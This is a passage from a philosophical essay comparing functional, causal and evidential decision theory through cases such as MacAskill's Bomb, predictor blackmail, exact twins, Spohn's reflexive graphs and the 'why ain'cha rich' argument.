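Premise 1 also leaves open when the disposition has to be profitable. Parfit returns to the islander who ignores threats, but now a rescue party has just landed on the beach. If the islander hands over the coconut, he will soon be free. His disposition once saved his life, but it would now be rational for him to lose that disposition if he could, and Parfit sees no reason why he should act on it while he still has it. Gauthier could require the disposition to be profitable at the time of the act. But then he would lose his argument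 for keeping promises, because being trustworthy benefits people while they are negotiating an agreement and may be purely a disadvantage when they have to keep it.

### Gauthier's case for premise 3

On the standard self-interest theory of rationality, people should hold whatever beliefs will serve them best. Gauthier first defended his own theory by arguing that believing it would serve them best, and concluded that it was true. Parfit reports an objection by Shelly Kagan. If the self-interest theory is true, Gauthier's theory is false, because the two conflict. If the self-interest theory is false, its recommendation to believe Gauthier's theory does not support that theory. Gauthier later argued directly from the benefits of accepting his theory, but Parfit answers that the benefits of a belief are not evidence that it is true.

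Gauthier has a better argument in his 1994 paper. He considers the objection that the weight of the farmer's reasons can change. When the farmer promises to help with his neighbour's harvest, his strongest reason is that promising and then helping is the best course he can choose, but when the time comes to help, the afternoon he would lose matters more. Gauthier replies that the farmer can foresee this change, so he still cannot promise sincerely.

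The reply shows that certain beliefs about rationality prevent people from making useful promises, but not that those beliefs are false. Gauthier finds it "surprising and troubling" that acting successfully on one's reasons can make one's life go worse. Parfit accepts that this can happen, and points out that the self-interest theory itself implies that people should acquire the profitable disposition, by hypnosis if necessary.

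### The $1 demand and the bomb

Under FDT, Schwarz's victim should not pay even $1 to avoid ruin if the blackmailer is reliable enough, because someone who would refuse probably wouldn't have received the demand. Schwarz asks how this is relevant to a person who has received it: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that neither he nor Yudkowsky and Soares can prove their judgements from neutral premises. If "on the table" means "within her causal influence", his remark restates CDT. But it is hard to see another sense in which she could still choose not to have received the demand.

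MacAskill raises the stakes in a case called Bomb. The agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of her to predict her choice. He put the bomb in Left if he predicted that she would take Right, and otherwise left it empty. He makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. He left a note saying that he had predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and will never face another prediction.

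CDT and EDT both tell her to pay the $100. FDT compares the two outputs, where *D* is the value of her life in dollars:

```
Average cost if the output is "Left":     D / 10^24
Average cost if the output is "Right":    $100
```

Functional decision theory therefore recommends taking the bomb unless her life is worth more than $10^26. Fisher's theory recommends the same if the critical point comes before the simulation.

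MacAskill thinks any plausible theory should respect a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what state the world is in and how much utility each act would bring her should choose the act that brings the most. FDT violates this principle. One could object that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact, but MacAskill replies that a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well.

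MacAskill does not say what the simulated agent saw, and the case needs this detail. If she saw an empty Left box, the prediction does not depend on how the real agent responds to a bomb, and FDT lets the real agent take Right. FDT recommends Left only if the predictor forecast what she would do on seeing the bomb. *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems*, a defence of FDT, specifies in its version that the predictor plants the bomb if she would take Right either on learning that there is a bomb or on learning that there isn't.

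The objection applies even when the predictor has made no error. Suppose a predictor who is right 99.9% of the time puts everyone to sleep and wakes only those he predicts would cut off a leg thirty years later. Under FDT, someone who values waking enough should then cut off her leg, even though she has already been awake for thirty years and gains nothing by it. Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure, but paying the driver seems much more sensible. Our approval may come more from the hitchhiker's promise to someone who saved his life than from FDT's reasoning.

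### What she would have committed to

Before the prediction, an agent should be glad to commit to taking Left, because she would save $100 at a risk of one in a trillion trillion. A causal decision theorist agrees, as long as the commitment can still affect the prediction. Defenders of FDT ask why it should matter whether she could have committed at the time. They argue that if the plan was worth committing to, she can simply carry it out.

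*A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* presents this as an argument between a person and her future self, who will face the transparent boxes tomorrow. The present self wants her to take one box, because that will almost certainly make her rich. The future self answers that the boxes are already full or empty, and that she is the one choosing. The article replies that the two selves are the same person, so the later point of view doesn't automatically win. Following the earlier one also makes her better off in general. The article compares the agent in Bomb to someone who accepts a good bet on a fair coin and loses. We wouldn't criticise a theory for recommending the bet just because we stipulated that the coin would land tails.

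This argument assumes that an agent should still follow a plan after she learns that it has turned out badly. The argument does not rely on doubt about the bomb, so she can accept it even if she is certain that the bomb is real. But her certainty makes the assumption harder to defend, because she wants the same things as before and knows everything she knew then, plus the fact that the gamble has failed. The comparison with the coin also fails here, because the gambler has nothing left to decide once the coin lands, whereas the agent in Bomb can still save her life for $100. The argument supports premise 1, that Left was the best plan, but premise 3 still needs a defence.

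### Whether she is the simulation

If the predictor simulated her in enough detail, she may not be able to tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. If she is the simulation, choosing Left causes the predictor to leave the bomb out, so even a causal decision theorist has some reason to choose Left.

Suppose that she cares only about what happens to the real person, and let *r* be the probability that she is that person:

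```
Expected gain from Left, as the simulation:      (1 − r) × 100
Expected loss from Left, as the real person:     r × (D − 100)

Left is better if    r < 100/D
```

If her life is worth $1,000,000, she should take Left only if the chance that she is real is below one in 10,000, so an even chance of being the simulation is far too low to justify taking it.

However, *r* also depends on what she expects to do. Suppose the predictor always shows the simulated person a bomb. If the agent is confident that she would take Left, a real person like her would almost never see a bomb, so seeing one is overwhelming evidence that she is the simulation. Taking Left then makes sense. If she is confident that she would take Right, both the real person and the simulation see a bomb, so *r* is one half and she should take Right. The simulation argument therefore supports whichever choice she already expects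 to make.

The argument also assumes that the simulation has experiences like hers, and that she would care about the real person if she were the simulation. A critic can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious. A defender can answer that if the agent can use this fact to tell that she is real, she has information that the simulation lacked, so the simulation may be a poor guide to what she will do. In any case, blackmailers may judge victims by their character rather than by simulating them.

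Once she is certain that she is real, *r* is 1 and the simulation argument gives her no reason to take Left. FDT still recommends Left if the simulated agent was equally certain, though mistaken. The simulation argument may make this recommendation easier to accept, but FDT does not rely on it.

### How often anyone sees the bomb

Another defence is that the agent's choice determines how often such situations arise. Suppose a trillion trillion people face the boxes. If all of them would take Left even on seeing a bomb, about one burns to death and the others keep their $100. If all of them would take Right, nearly everyone finds a bomb and pays the $100. MacAskill describes only the one unlucky person and leaves out everyone who benefited.

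But in that case the agent is alone in the universe and will never face another prediction, so the others are only people who might have existed, or other ways her own life might have gone. The defence assumes that these unrealised possibilities still count after she has seen the bomb. Meacham's cohesive theory makes the same assumption when it uses an agent's initial credences.

One way she might know that the predictor has made a mistake is to infer it from seeing the bomb and knowing that she will take Left. But if she takes Right after all, the prediction was correct, so she cannot treat the mistake as settled while she is still deciding. Under FDT, she should therefore still take Left.

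Alternatively, she might have independent evidence, such as a log showing that the predictor's machine jammed and recorded "Right" without completing the simulation. If nobody forecast how she would respond to a bomb and such a log together, her response cannot affect whether there is a bomb, so by FDT's own formula she should pay the $100. Similarly, Schwarz's victim should pay the $1 if she discovers that the blackmailer sent the demand by accident, without consulting any prediction.

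This makes FDT less extreme than Gauthier's view of the 1980s. Chappell's *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* uses a variation on Parfit's islander case against Yudkowsky's approach. Joe has visibly become someone who ignores threats, but a mental glitch leads his neighbour Tom to threaten him with a bomb anyway. Joe ignores the threat, and both die. Chappell concludes that it was good to have the disposition but foolish to act on it. FDT can support the same conclusion if Joe has separate evidence that Tom is confused and would have threatened anyone. It recommends ignoring the threat only if a threat is normally a sign that Tom expects Joe to give in, and Tom rarely misjudges this.

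Bomb remains a counterexample, because the agent has no such evidence. Anyone who accepts Guaranteed Payoffs still has a good reason to reject FDT.

### The cost of keeping the principle

*A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* argues that FDT's rivals have to give up something equally plausible. Given two less controversial assumptions about preference, no theory can satisfy all three of these principles:

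- **Dominance across states:** If one act does at least as well as another in every state that the agent cannot influence, and better in some, she should prefer it. EDT violates this when it recommends one-boxing.
- **Guarantees:** If one act makes something good available to her later, she should prefer it to an act that is certain to give her something worse. CDT violates this.
- **Certain outcomes:** If she is certain what two acts would bring her, both as effects and on the evidence, she should prefer the one with the better outcome. FDT violates this in Bomb.

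The argument against CDT uses a case by the philosopher Jack Spencer, in which an agent takes one of three boxes. Box 3 contains $40, and Boxes 1 and 2 contain $100 between them. If a predictor expects her to take Box 1 or Box 2, he puts the $100 in the other one. If he expects her to take Box 3, he puts $50 in each. Whatever she believes about the contents, at least one of the first two boxes is worth $50 or more in expectation, so under CDT she never takes the $40. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, she gets $1 on average.

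Now suppose that she can take $10 and leave before the game starts, and that the predictor makes his prediction only if she stays. A causal agent foresees that she would choose an almost worthless box, so she takes the $10, although she could have stayed and taken the $40. The article also gives a version with much worse outcomes, in which a causal agent always chooses to burn to death when she could have walked into another room and eaten a cookie. An FDT agent, by contrast, almost never burns to death in Bomb.

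A problem for EDT is that it can lead an agent to avoid information. An evidential agent who cannot see inside the boxes takes one box and expects about $1,000,000. If someone is going to tell her what the predictor did before she chooses, she expects to take both boxes and leave with about $1,000. She would therefore pay up to almost $999,000 to remain ignorant, although she could listen and still take one box.

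These cases show that a single shocking verdict is not enough to choose between the theories, but that doesn't mean the verdicts are equally bad. The causal agent goes wrong because she correctly predicts her own later choice, whereas the agent in Bomb knowingly picks death over a $100 fee. Rejecting the principle about certain outcomes is also not enough to establish FDT. According to the article, an agent following Gauthier's later view would one-box in the transparent Newcomb problem but pay the $100 in Bomb, where keeping a commitment to Left would be worse for her than never having made one.

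### Exact twins again

Guaranteed Payoffs does not apply in the twin case, because the agent has observed nothing about her twin's choice and so isn't certain what either act would bring her. Suppose that the twins are deterministic computer programs with exactly the same inputs. Unless something malfunctions, they will either both get $1,000,000 or both get $1,000. If she is 99% confident that her twin will defect, CDT assigns a value of $10,000 to cooperating and $11,000 to defecting. But she should expect to get $1,000,000 if she cooperates and $1,000 if she defects.

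This argument does not depend on premise 3. It uses what she knows when she chooses, not a disposition she once had reason to acquire or a point of view she has since abandoned. A causal decision theorist can still reply that a friend who had seen the twin's choice would tell her to defect, whatever that choice was. But the friend would know something she doesn't, and a friend advising the twin would also tell him to defect.

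If she alone saw on a screen that her twin had cooperated, their inputs would differ and their choices would no longer have to match. His choice would depend on what their procedure outputs when there is no screen, so FDT would allow her to defect. In Bomb, by contrast, the predictor forecasts her response to what she sees.

The argument for cooperating is also weaker when the twins are less alike. An exact copy will match the agent's choice even if she decides on a whim. Someone merely similar may match it only when both think about the money in the usual way, and an unusual argument from decision theory could make them choose differently.

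One can therefore reject premise 3, pay the blackmailer, take Right in Bomb and still cooperate with an exact twin. EDT recommends these three choices, as does the "updateful" version of FDT that MacDermott and colleagues describe, in which an agent takes her observations as given. The objections from the $1 demand and Bomb concern disregarding what one has observed, so they do not apply to FDT's treatment of the twins.

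### FDT as a theory of commitment

Some defenders propose separating FDT's advice from the claim that following it is rational. Everyone agrees that commitments can be useful, so a person could make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been best to have committed to. Working out what this commitment requires would be a separate study from working out which acts are rational. Someone who had made the commitment would pay the hitchhiker's driver, refuse the blackmailer and take Left in Bomb. She could agree with MacAskill that taking Left is irrational and do it anyway, out of a kind of loyalty to her past self.

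This proposal gives up premise 3, so Parfit's objection no longer applies. But it also gives up Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that refusing the blackmailer is the rational choice.

The commitment also doesn't always give the same advice as FDT. If the twin merely happens to be similar to the agent, a commitment to cooperate would not have been the best one to make, judged by its effects. The proposal still needs a theory of counterpossible suppositions to get FDT's answer in that case.

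If Gauthier is right about sincere intentions, someone who regards taking Left as irrational may also be unable to commit to it just by deciding to, and a good predictor would notice. She might manage it if she cared enough about being loyal to her past self, but the agent in MacAskill's case has no such desire. She could instead make herself unable to reconsider, but CDT already recommends binding oneself when doing so will influence the prediction.

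## Getting the same conduct while keeping causal decision theory

A causal decision theorist can sometimes refuse blackmail or cooperate with a twin without giving up CDT. She can bind herself in advance, come to want different things, or redraw her causal graph to include her own decision as a cause.

### Binding before the prediction

In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) use the puzzle of Satan's Apple to show how valuable binding can be. Eve stays in Eden if she can bind herself to take only a million pieces, but if she just plans to stop there, the next piece will still look worth taking when she reaches it. They hold that if she cannot bind herself and is sure that none of her choices will influence later ones, rationality requires her to take every piece and lose Eden.

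To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, who each decide about one piece. Adviser 37 cannot affect the others, so he should advise taking his piece. If he thinks the others are like him, refusing would make him more confident that they refuse too. But the three philosophers are causal decision theorists, so they give this no weight. Adviser 37 is in the same position as a twin in the prisoner's dilemma.

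Schwarz takes Arntzenius and colleagues to conclude that ideally rational agents need a capacity for binding. They make the weaker claim that rational people should welcome the capacity, but that lacking it is not a defect of rationality. In their view, someone without it who comes to ruin does so because she lacks an ability, not because she reasons badly. On this view, a victim who could not bind herself makes no mistake when she pays the blackmailer. If she could easily have bound herself and knew what was coming, her mistake was failing to do so. Meacham, whose cohesive theory needs no binding, rejects this defence of the standard theory.

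CDT recommends binding oneself only while doing so can still influence the prediction or the copy. Someone about to be copied would pay up to $999,000 to bind herself to cooperate, because her copy would inherit the binding and each would get $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. After the copying, the same binding would cost her $1,000 whatever her twin did. If her twin is not a copy and merely happens to think like her, binding costs her $1,000 at any time. He may well be considering the same step at the same moment, but CDT ignores that correlation, just as it ignores the correlation between their acts.

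Eve's binding has to be perfect. If she had even a tiny independent chance of lapsing at every later piece, she would almost certainly take infinitely many. A blackmail victim, however, benefits even from imperfect resolve. Suppose the victim's resolve would fail one time in ten. If the blackmailer can foresee the lapses, the victim loses $100 on average instead of $1,000. If the blackmailer knows only how often they happen, the blackmailer would lose $899,900 on average by making a threat, and so doesn't make one.

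Binding makes the victim refuse without making her refusal a rational decision. Schwarz describes the bound person as an automaton who carries out a plan and decides nothing when the time comes. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, compares such a mechanism to a doomsday machine inside someone's head. He also imagines poisoning a person's soup and regretting it once the person has drunk it, when no antidote exists. He would have killed freely, but he would not have chosen to kill at any time after the person drank the soup. Similarly, a bound victim chose to refuse before the letter came. If the binding failed while she was holding the letter, she should pay, according to CDT.

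Few victims know in advance that a blackmailer will study them. A person could bind herself to refuse every letter as a precaution, but this is worthwhile only if a refuser's chance of getting a letter is below 0.1%. She would be relying on a forecast about the blackmailers she might meet, and if one wrote to her by mistake, she would lose $1,000,000 with no chance to reconsider.

### Caring about the twin

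Schwarz proposes changing what the agent wants. If he were designing an agent to do well in a world like ours, he would build one that follows CDT and cares about other people.

To see how much she must care, let the dollar amounts in the twin case stand for money alone, and suppose she values each dollar her twin receives at *w* dollars of her own:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
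| **Agent cooperates** | 1,000,000 + 1,000,000w | 1,001,000w |
| **Agent defects** | 1,001,000 | 1,000 + 1,000w |

Cooperating is better in both columns if *w* is above 0.001, so she needs to care about her twin only slightly more than a thousandth as much as she cares about herself. FDT recommends cooperating if *q*, the probability that the other player shares her procedure, is above 0.001. The thresholds are the same because in both calculations she compares the $1,000 she gives up with the $1,000,000 she provides, multiplied by *w* or *q*.

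Other payoffs can require much more concern for the clone. In Schwarz's version, two prisoners serve one year each if both stay silent and five each if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten. When the clone confesses, they serve ten years in total whatever the agent does. Staying silent is therefore dominant only if she cares at least as much about the clone's years as about her own, as Schwarz assumes she does. If she gives the clone's years less weight than her own but more than one ninth as much, she does best to match the clone's choice, so CDT's advice depends on what she expects the clone to do.

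### Being too proud to pay

Pride can do for the blackmail victim what concern does for the twin, but it has to be far stronger. Let *h* be the cost that her pride attaches to giving in:

```
Pay:       −1,000 − h
Refuse:    −1,000,000

Refusing is better if    h > 999,000
```

She has to mind giving in almost as much as she minds ruin. A smaller demand requires a slightly larger *h*, which must exceed $999,999 if the blackmailer asks for only $1. Schwarz also mentions a vengeful victim, who would rather ruin both himself and the blackmailer than submit. Publication costs the blackmailer $1,000,000 too, so the desire for revenge is enough to make the victim refuse if he values each dollar the blackmailer loses at more than about 99.8 cents of his own money.

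These preferences deter a blackmailer only if they are in place and visible before the blackmailer picks a victim. They still leave the victim with a real decision, and refusing is rational under CDT even after the letter arrives. They also produce cooperation between twins who merely happen to be alike, as long as both already care about each other. But under CDT, a selfish player has no reason to acquire such concern for such a twin, because by her present values it would only lose her $1,000.

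Schwarz thinks situations like these came up often in our evolutionary history, so one might expect evolution to have favoured people who refuse blackmail and cooperate. He says evolution could have done this by shaping what people want instead of how they decide, and recommends Brian Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* and Simon Blackburn's *Ruling Passions* for fuller accounts.

Concern can spread in this way only if people who have it tend to meet each other. Suppose that caring people always cooperate and selfish people always defect. Caring people meet another caring person with probability *a*, and selfish people meet a caring person with probability *b*. With the payoffs of the twin case, selfish people earn $1,000 more if everyone meets at random, because *a* and *b* are then equal. Caring people earn more only if *a* − *b* is above 0.001, so a very slight tendency for them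 to find each other is enough.

Changing an agent's preferences is a less precise way to get this conduct than adopting FDT. A proud victim also refuses blackmailers who ignore predictions, and loses $1,000,000 where FDT would have her pay $1,000. A caring player cooperates even with a stranger she can see has already defected. The hitchhiker in the desert needs a different preference, such as a dislike of breaking promises that outweighs $1,000. In Newcomb's problem there may be nobody to care about, and Schwarz accepts that his agent would take both boxes. He thinks such a situation practically never arises in worlds like ours.

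A defender of FDT can also object that the proposal addresses a different problem. In the original twin case, the payoffs already include everything the players care about, so a woman who loves her twin faces a different case. If we restate the payoffs so that defecting is better for her even counting her love, she should defect according to CDT. Schwarz's proposal explains how causal agents could prosper among other people, but not why someone who really has the stated utilities should cooperate.

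### MacIntosh on preferring to retaliate

MacIntosh argues that rationality can require a person to change her preferences. The leader wants as little harm as possible, but with the earlier numbers, she has better prospects if she would retaliate against an attack. On MacIntosh's view, she should therefore come to prefer minimal harm unless the rival attacks, and retaliation above everything else if he does.

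If an attack comes, retaliating is the best act by her new preferences. She follows the standard theory throughout, since she maximises on her old preferences when she changes them and on her new ones when she retaliates. Changing her preferences also removes the reversion problem that MacIntosh raised against Gauthier. After the attack, her old wish to minimise harm gives her no reason to change back, because she no longer has it. She would have a reason to become peaceful again only in a strange case, such as someone offering to retaliate for her on condition that she became a pacifist.

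MacIntosh reports that Kavka and Lewis had considered a similar idea and rejected it, because a new desire to retaliate might conflict with the leader's other desires, and retaliating might then be wrong, all things considered. He answers that she must revise her whole set of desires so that, after an attack, none outranks the desire to retaliate.

An obvious worry is that she gives up her ends instead of serving them. MacIntosh tests this with his Gift Dilemma, in which someone will give you something you badly want only if you come to badly want not to have it. He thinks you should change your preference, because a preference is satisfied when what you preferred comes about, even if you no longer prefer it by then. Similarly, a will can satisfy someone's preference that their family inherit, even though that person is dead by then.

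This answers the worry when the rival is deterred, because the leader gets the minimal harm she originally wanted. It is much less satisfying when deterrence fails, since she then brings about the outcome she originally ranked last. MacIntosh can reply that the gamble was a good one by her original preferences. That justifies coming to want retaliation, but Gauthier had tried to show that retaliating could be rational for a leader who still wanted to minimise harm. MacIntosh's leader no longer wants that, and few people would deny that someone who wants retaliation above all else has a reason to retaliate.

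The change must also come before the rival decides whether to attack, just as binding must come before the prediction. It requires the ability to choose what one wants most, which may be at least as rare as the ability to bind oneself.

### Spohn's reflexive model and the toxin puzzle

Wolfgang Spohn defended two-boxing for many years before he came to see the two-boxers' complaint that irrationality is rewarded as self-pitying. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he argues that causal decision theorists should one-box. His model adds a variable to the agent's graph and leaves her desires unchanged.

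An ordinary decision graph shows the agent's act and its effects, but not the decision that causes the act. Spohn adds this decision as a separate node, which represents the beliefs and desires that lead the agent to an intention. He calls the result a reflexive graph because the agent uses it to represent her own decision situation.

The toxin puzzle shows what the extra node does. In Spohn's version the reward is $10,000, a device reads the agent's intention by midnight, and she would drink the toxin at noon. What she should do depends on when she decides:

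```
Late decision:     reading ──────────────────→ reward
                   decision ──→ drinking ────→ sickness

Early decision:    decision ──→ reading ─────→ reward
                           └──→ drinking ────→ sickness
```

If she decides at noon, the device has already taken its reading, and she should not drink. If she decides before midnight, her decision causes both the reading and the drinking. Deciding to drink would then bring her $10,000 and a few hours of sickness, and she considers the money well worth the sickness.

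Spohn argues that being decided includes refusing to reconsider, which answers the objection that at noon she can still ask herself whether to go through with it. He allows that people change their minds, as when a woman sincerely intends to marry a man and two weeks later firmly does not. But people who expect to decide again have not, from their own point of view, decided yet. So once she has decided to drink, she walks in at noon and drinks without further thought.

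This comes close to binding. No mechanism stops Spohn's agent from reconsidering, but in the model, drinking is rational only if she doesn't. If she wonders at noon whether to drink, she is in the late graph, where drinking is irrational under CDT.

### The same graph for Newcomb's problem

Spohn's graph of Newcomb's problem has arrows from the agent's decision to both the prediction and the act. MacDermott and colleagues draw a similar graph, but with a decision rule in place of a decision made at a particular time. If the agent's decision influences the prediction, she should decide to take one box.

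He then has to recover an ordinary graph by deleting the decision:

1. The prediction and the act were both effects of the decision, so they remain correlated after he deletes it. The usual rule connects them with an arrow from the earlier event to the later one, here from the prediction to the act.
2. CDT cuts every arrow that leads into an act, because the agent is about to settle the act herself. Cutting this arrow would remove the correlation, and she would take both boxes.
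3. Spohn therefore draws the arrow from the act to the prediction, so that it survives the cut. One-boxing then has the same large advantage as under EDT.

The reversed arrow means that the act and the earlier prediction had a common cause, which the smaller graph leaves out. It does not mean that the act causes the prediction. Spohn defends drawing the arrow this way by arguing that the causal structure should not depend on whether a side effect of the decision happens before or after the act.

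Spohn regards this as CDT because a correlation counts only when the decision itself produces it. If a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, he would still advise smoking. If the desire itself caused cancer by some route other than smoking, a rational person should not even have the desire. Ellery Eells, whose work Spohn builds on, had modeled Newcomb's problem like the gene case, where an unknown factor causes both the decision and the prediction. In that model, an agent who knows her own decision situation learns nothing more about the prediction from her act, so she should take both boxes.

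The main objection to Spohn's graph is that in the usual story the agent learns about the boxes only after the predictor has filled them, so her decision seems to come too late to influence the prediction. Spohn suggests that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along, simply by being rational, and that deliberating only reveals this to her. People have many beliefs they have never thought about, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa, and he thinks commitments can be like this. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account of Newcomb's problem, but not of his account of the toxin puzzle.

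The concession is important because a belief about polar bears rests on things a person already knows about the world, while it is much less clear what would have committed her to one-boxing before she had heard of the problem. If she finds no such commitment, she is making a late decision, and on Spohn's own account she should take both boxes. Schwarz reads the proposal as advice to bind oneself to one-boxing in advance, which is a problem if some other predictor rewards two-boxers. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also reaches one-boxing, but by adding non-causal knowledge to a causal model. This is closer to FDT, whose graph has arrows that do not stand for causes.

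We can apply Spohn's model to blackmail in the same way. A victim who had firmly decided to refuse before the blackmailer studied her should refuse if a letter comes, though she will usually not get one, while a victim who first considers the question after getting the letter should pay.

### Dependency equilibria

Spohn's *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (2003) extends the approach to the prisoner's dilemma. In a Nash equilibrium, the players choose independently. Robert Aumann's correlated equilibria allow their choices to be correlated, but still require that no player could gain by departing from her part on her own. Joint defection is the only equilibrium of either kind in the prisoner's dilemma.

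Spohn instead evaluates each act by what the other player is likely to do given that act. With the payoffs of the twin case:

```
Cooperate:   1,000,000 × P(he cooperates | she cooperates)
Defect:      1,000,000 × P(he cooperates | she defects) + 1,000
```

A dependency equilibrium is a set of probabilities for the players' joint choices in which every act a player might perform is at least as good, by this measure, as her alternatives. If an act has probability zero, Spohn gives it a tiny probability and lets that probability shrink towards zero.

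Joint cooperation is an equilibrium of this kind. If both players almost always cooperate, and when one defects the other nearly always defects too, then cooperating is worth almost $1,000,000 and defecting little more than $1,000. This remains true as defection becomes rarer.

Joint defection is also an equilibrium, and there are many others in between. For example, each player could cooperate half the time, with the other player cooperating in 50.05% of the cases where the first cooperates and 49.95% of the cases where the first defects. Both acts are then worth $500,500. Joint cooperation is the best of these equilibria for the two players together, but the definition also allows the others. Spohn claims only that cooperating can be rational. Even that would undermine the standard argument for defecting throughout a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times, which starts from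 the premise that rational players must defect in the last round.

A dependency equilibrium seems to require each player's act to influence the other's, which would be a causal loop. Spohn resolves this as he does in Newcomb's problem. If the players' decision situations are causally entangled, their acts need not influence each other, and the loop appears only because the smaller causal graph leaves the decisions out. Such entanglement is easy to imagine among people who meet, since their gestures and emotions reveal their intentions before they act.

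Twins in separate rooms have no such contact at the time of choice. If the agent firmly decided to cooperate before someone copied her, her decision causes both acts, and Spohn's reasoning supports cooperating. If both twins were copied from an earlier original and decide only later, the common cause precedes their decisions, as in Eells's graph, and the agent's knowledge of her own decision situation removes her reason to cooperate. If the twins merely happen to think alike, neither decision influences the other and they have no common cause, so Spohn's model gives the agent no reason to cooperate.

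## Measuring which theory does better

Causal decision theorists look for ways to refuse blackmail and cooperate with twins because people who do so usually end up richer. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a stronger conclusion from this. Their main argument for FDT is that it performs much better than its rivals across many problems, which they think suggests it may be the correct theory of rational choice.

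### The argument from riches

Philosophers call this argument "why ain'cha rich?". It can be set out in three steps:

1. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box end up richer on average than people who take both.
2. If followers of one theory can expect to end up richer than equally placed followers of another, this is a reason to prefer the first theory.
3. So there is a reason to prefer a theory that recommends one-boxing.

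Lewis replies that the million was only ever there for irrational people, and that the two groups therefore face different options. One-boxers choose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while two-boxers usually choose between nothing and $1,000, so the two-boxers choose well given their options.

Greene denies that the predictor rewards irrationality. The predictor rewards anyone she expects to take one box, whether their reasons are good or bad. Greene reads Lewis as claiming only that the choice the predictor rewards is irrational. On that reading, Lewis accepts that rational people do worse here.

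Yudkowsky and Soares agree that some problems reward bad theories. They imagine a theory on which people should pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and a predictor who pays only people who follow it. These winnings are no reason to adopt the theory, because following it leads to terrible choices in almost every other problem. They argue that FDT has no such failures, so anyone who dismisses its winnings as a reward for irrationality is assuming the point in dispute. A causal decision theorist can answer that Bomb is such a failure. We therefore need judgements about particular cases to decide whose riches to discount, and the argument from riches can't replace them.

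### Counting the losses from blackmail

Which theory does better also depends on how we measure success. One example is the blackmailer who demands $1,000, threatens $1,000,000 of damage, and misjudges 0.09% of the people who would refuse but none of those who would pay.

| Measure | CDT | FDT | Which does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff once the letter has arrived | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | CDT, by $999,000 |
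| Average over everyone she considers | −$1,000 | −$900 | FDT, by $100 |
| Total over a lifetime | Depends on the environment | Depends on the environment | Depends on the environment |

If she considers a million followers of each theory, all the CDT followers get a letter and lose $1 billion in total, while only 900 FDT followers get one and lose $900 million in total. FDT does better on average but worse among people who get a letter, because the average includes the 999,100 FDT followers who never hear from her.

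Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. He thinks a better test is which theory gets better results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. Selfish CDT agents generally do better on that test, because one of the problems is what to do after receiving a blackmail letter, and they lose less in that situation. He admits that he can't prove his test is the right one.

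One of Schwarz's readers proposes to settle the matter by treating thought experiments like the tests programmers run on their code. Someone writes a program that takes a strategy and returns a score, and a theory passes if its strategy gets the highest possible score. The reader claims that only FDT passes every test. Schwarz replies that somebody still has to decide what counts as passing. In the blackmail case, a program that scores strategies from before the prediction returns −900 for refusing and −1,000 for paying. One that scores acts after the letter arrives returns −1,000,000 for refusing and −1,000 for paying. Both programs are precise, so we can't use precision to choose between them.

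### Testing theories like medicines

Greene offers a reason to prefer the average. He thinks decision theorists should test theories as pharmacists test drugs, by varying one thing, controlling for everything it does not affect, and observing the results. In Newcomb's problem, if an experimenter varies people's acts while holding the prediction fixed, two-boxers get $1,000 more. If the experimenter varies people's decision theories instead, the predictions change too, and one-boxers usually get the million. Greene concludes that the dispute is about what to vary, and that a one-boxer can accept a causal account of expected utility.

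He takes the idea of judging rules by their results from the economist Thomas Schelling. Suppose two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if their answers match. The usual axioms of game theory favour neither answer, and choosing at random wins half the time. Most people say "heads" and win much more often. For Schelling, the rule that works best is a rational rule, whatever its rationale. But this example doesn't help much with blackmail. Someone who expects her partner to say "heads" does best by saying it herself, so CDT also recommends following the rule. The refuser's rule works well on average, but following it ruins her once she has the letter.

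Greene argues for varying theories instead of acts because poor abilities, false beliefs and bad luck can all keep someone from her goals, but it would be odd if her rationality did too. Once we remove differences in those other factors, the people who do best should be the most rational. The argument is appealing, but it depends on what counts as luck. A causal decision theorist can say that a two-boxer who finds an empty box is unlucky in her circumstances, since nothing she can do now would fill it. Greene counts the empty box as a result of her theory. His test therefore gives one-boxers a clear standard, but I doubt it would persuade anyone who thinks rationality means making the best of one's situation.

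### When a theory's followers are rich for another reason

Whatever we vary, it is not enough to look at which theory's followers are richer. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends CDT with a series of problems that lead from the smoking lesion to Newcomb's problem. In one of them, the lesion affects which decision rule a person uses. Suppose that 90% of people whose rule recommends smoking have the lesion, compared with 10% of people whose rule recommends abstaining. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the smoking case, smoking is worth $1,000 and escaping fatal cancer is worth $1,000,000. Cancer kills 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of people without it. The average results are then:

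```
Rule recommends smoking:      1,000 + (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) × 1,000,000 = 109,000
Rule recommends abstaining:           (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.99) × 1,000,000 = 892,000
```

People whose rule recommends abstaining are on average $783,000 better off, yet converting someone to their rule would only deprive her of the pleasure of smoking, worth $1,000. The article argues that FDT should recommend smoking here too, because the decisions of other people who share one's decision function don't affect one's own health. Defenders of FDT therefore can't compare theories by simple averages either. Greene's experiment gives the right answer, because changing a person's theory doesn't change whether she has the lesion.

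The article would instead require a theory to work for actual problems with no fantastic elements and to agree with the intuitions that survive careful comparison of related problems. By this standard, the fact that one-boxers end up richer counts for little unless one-boxing still seems right after we have thought about the lesion problem.

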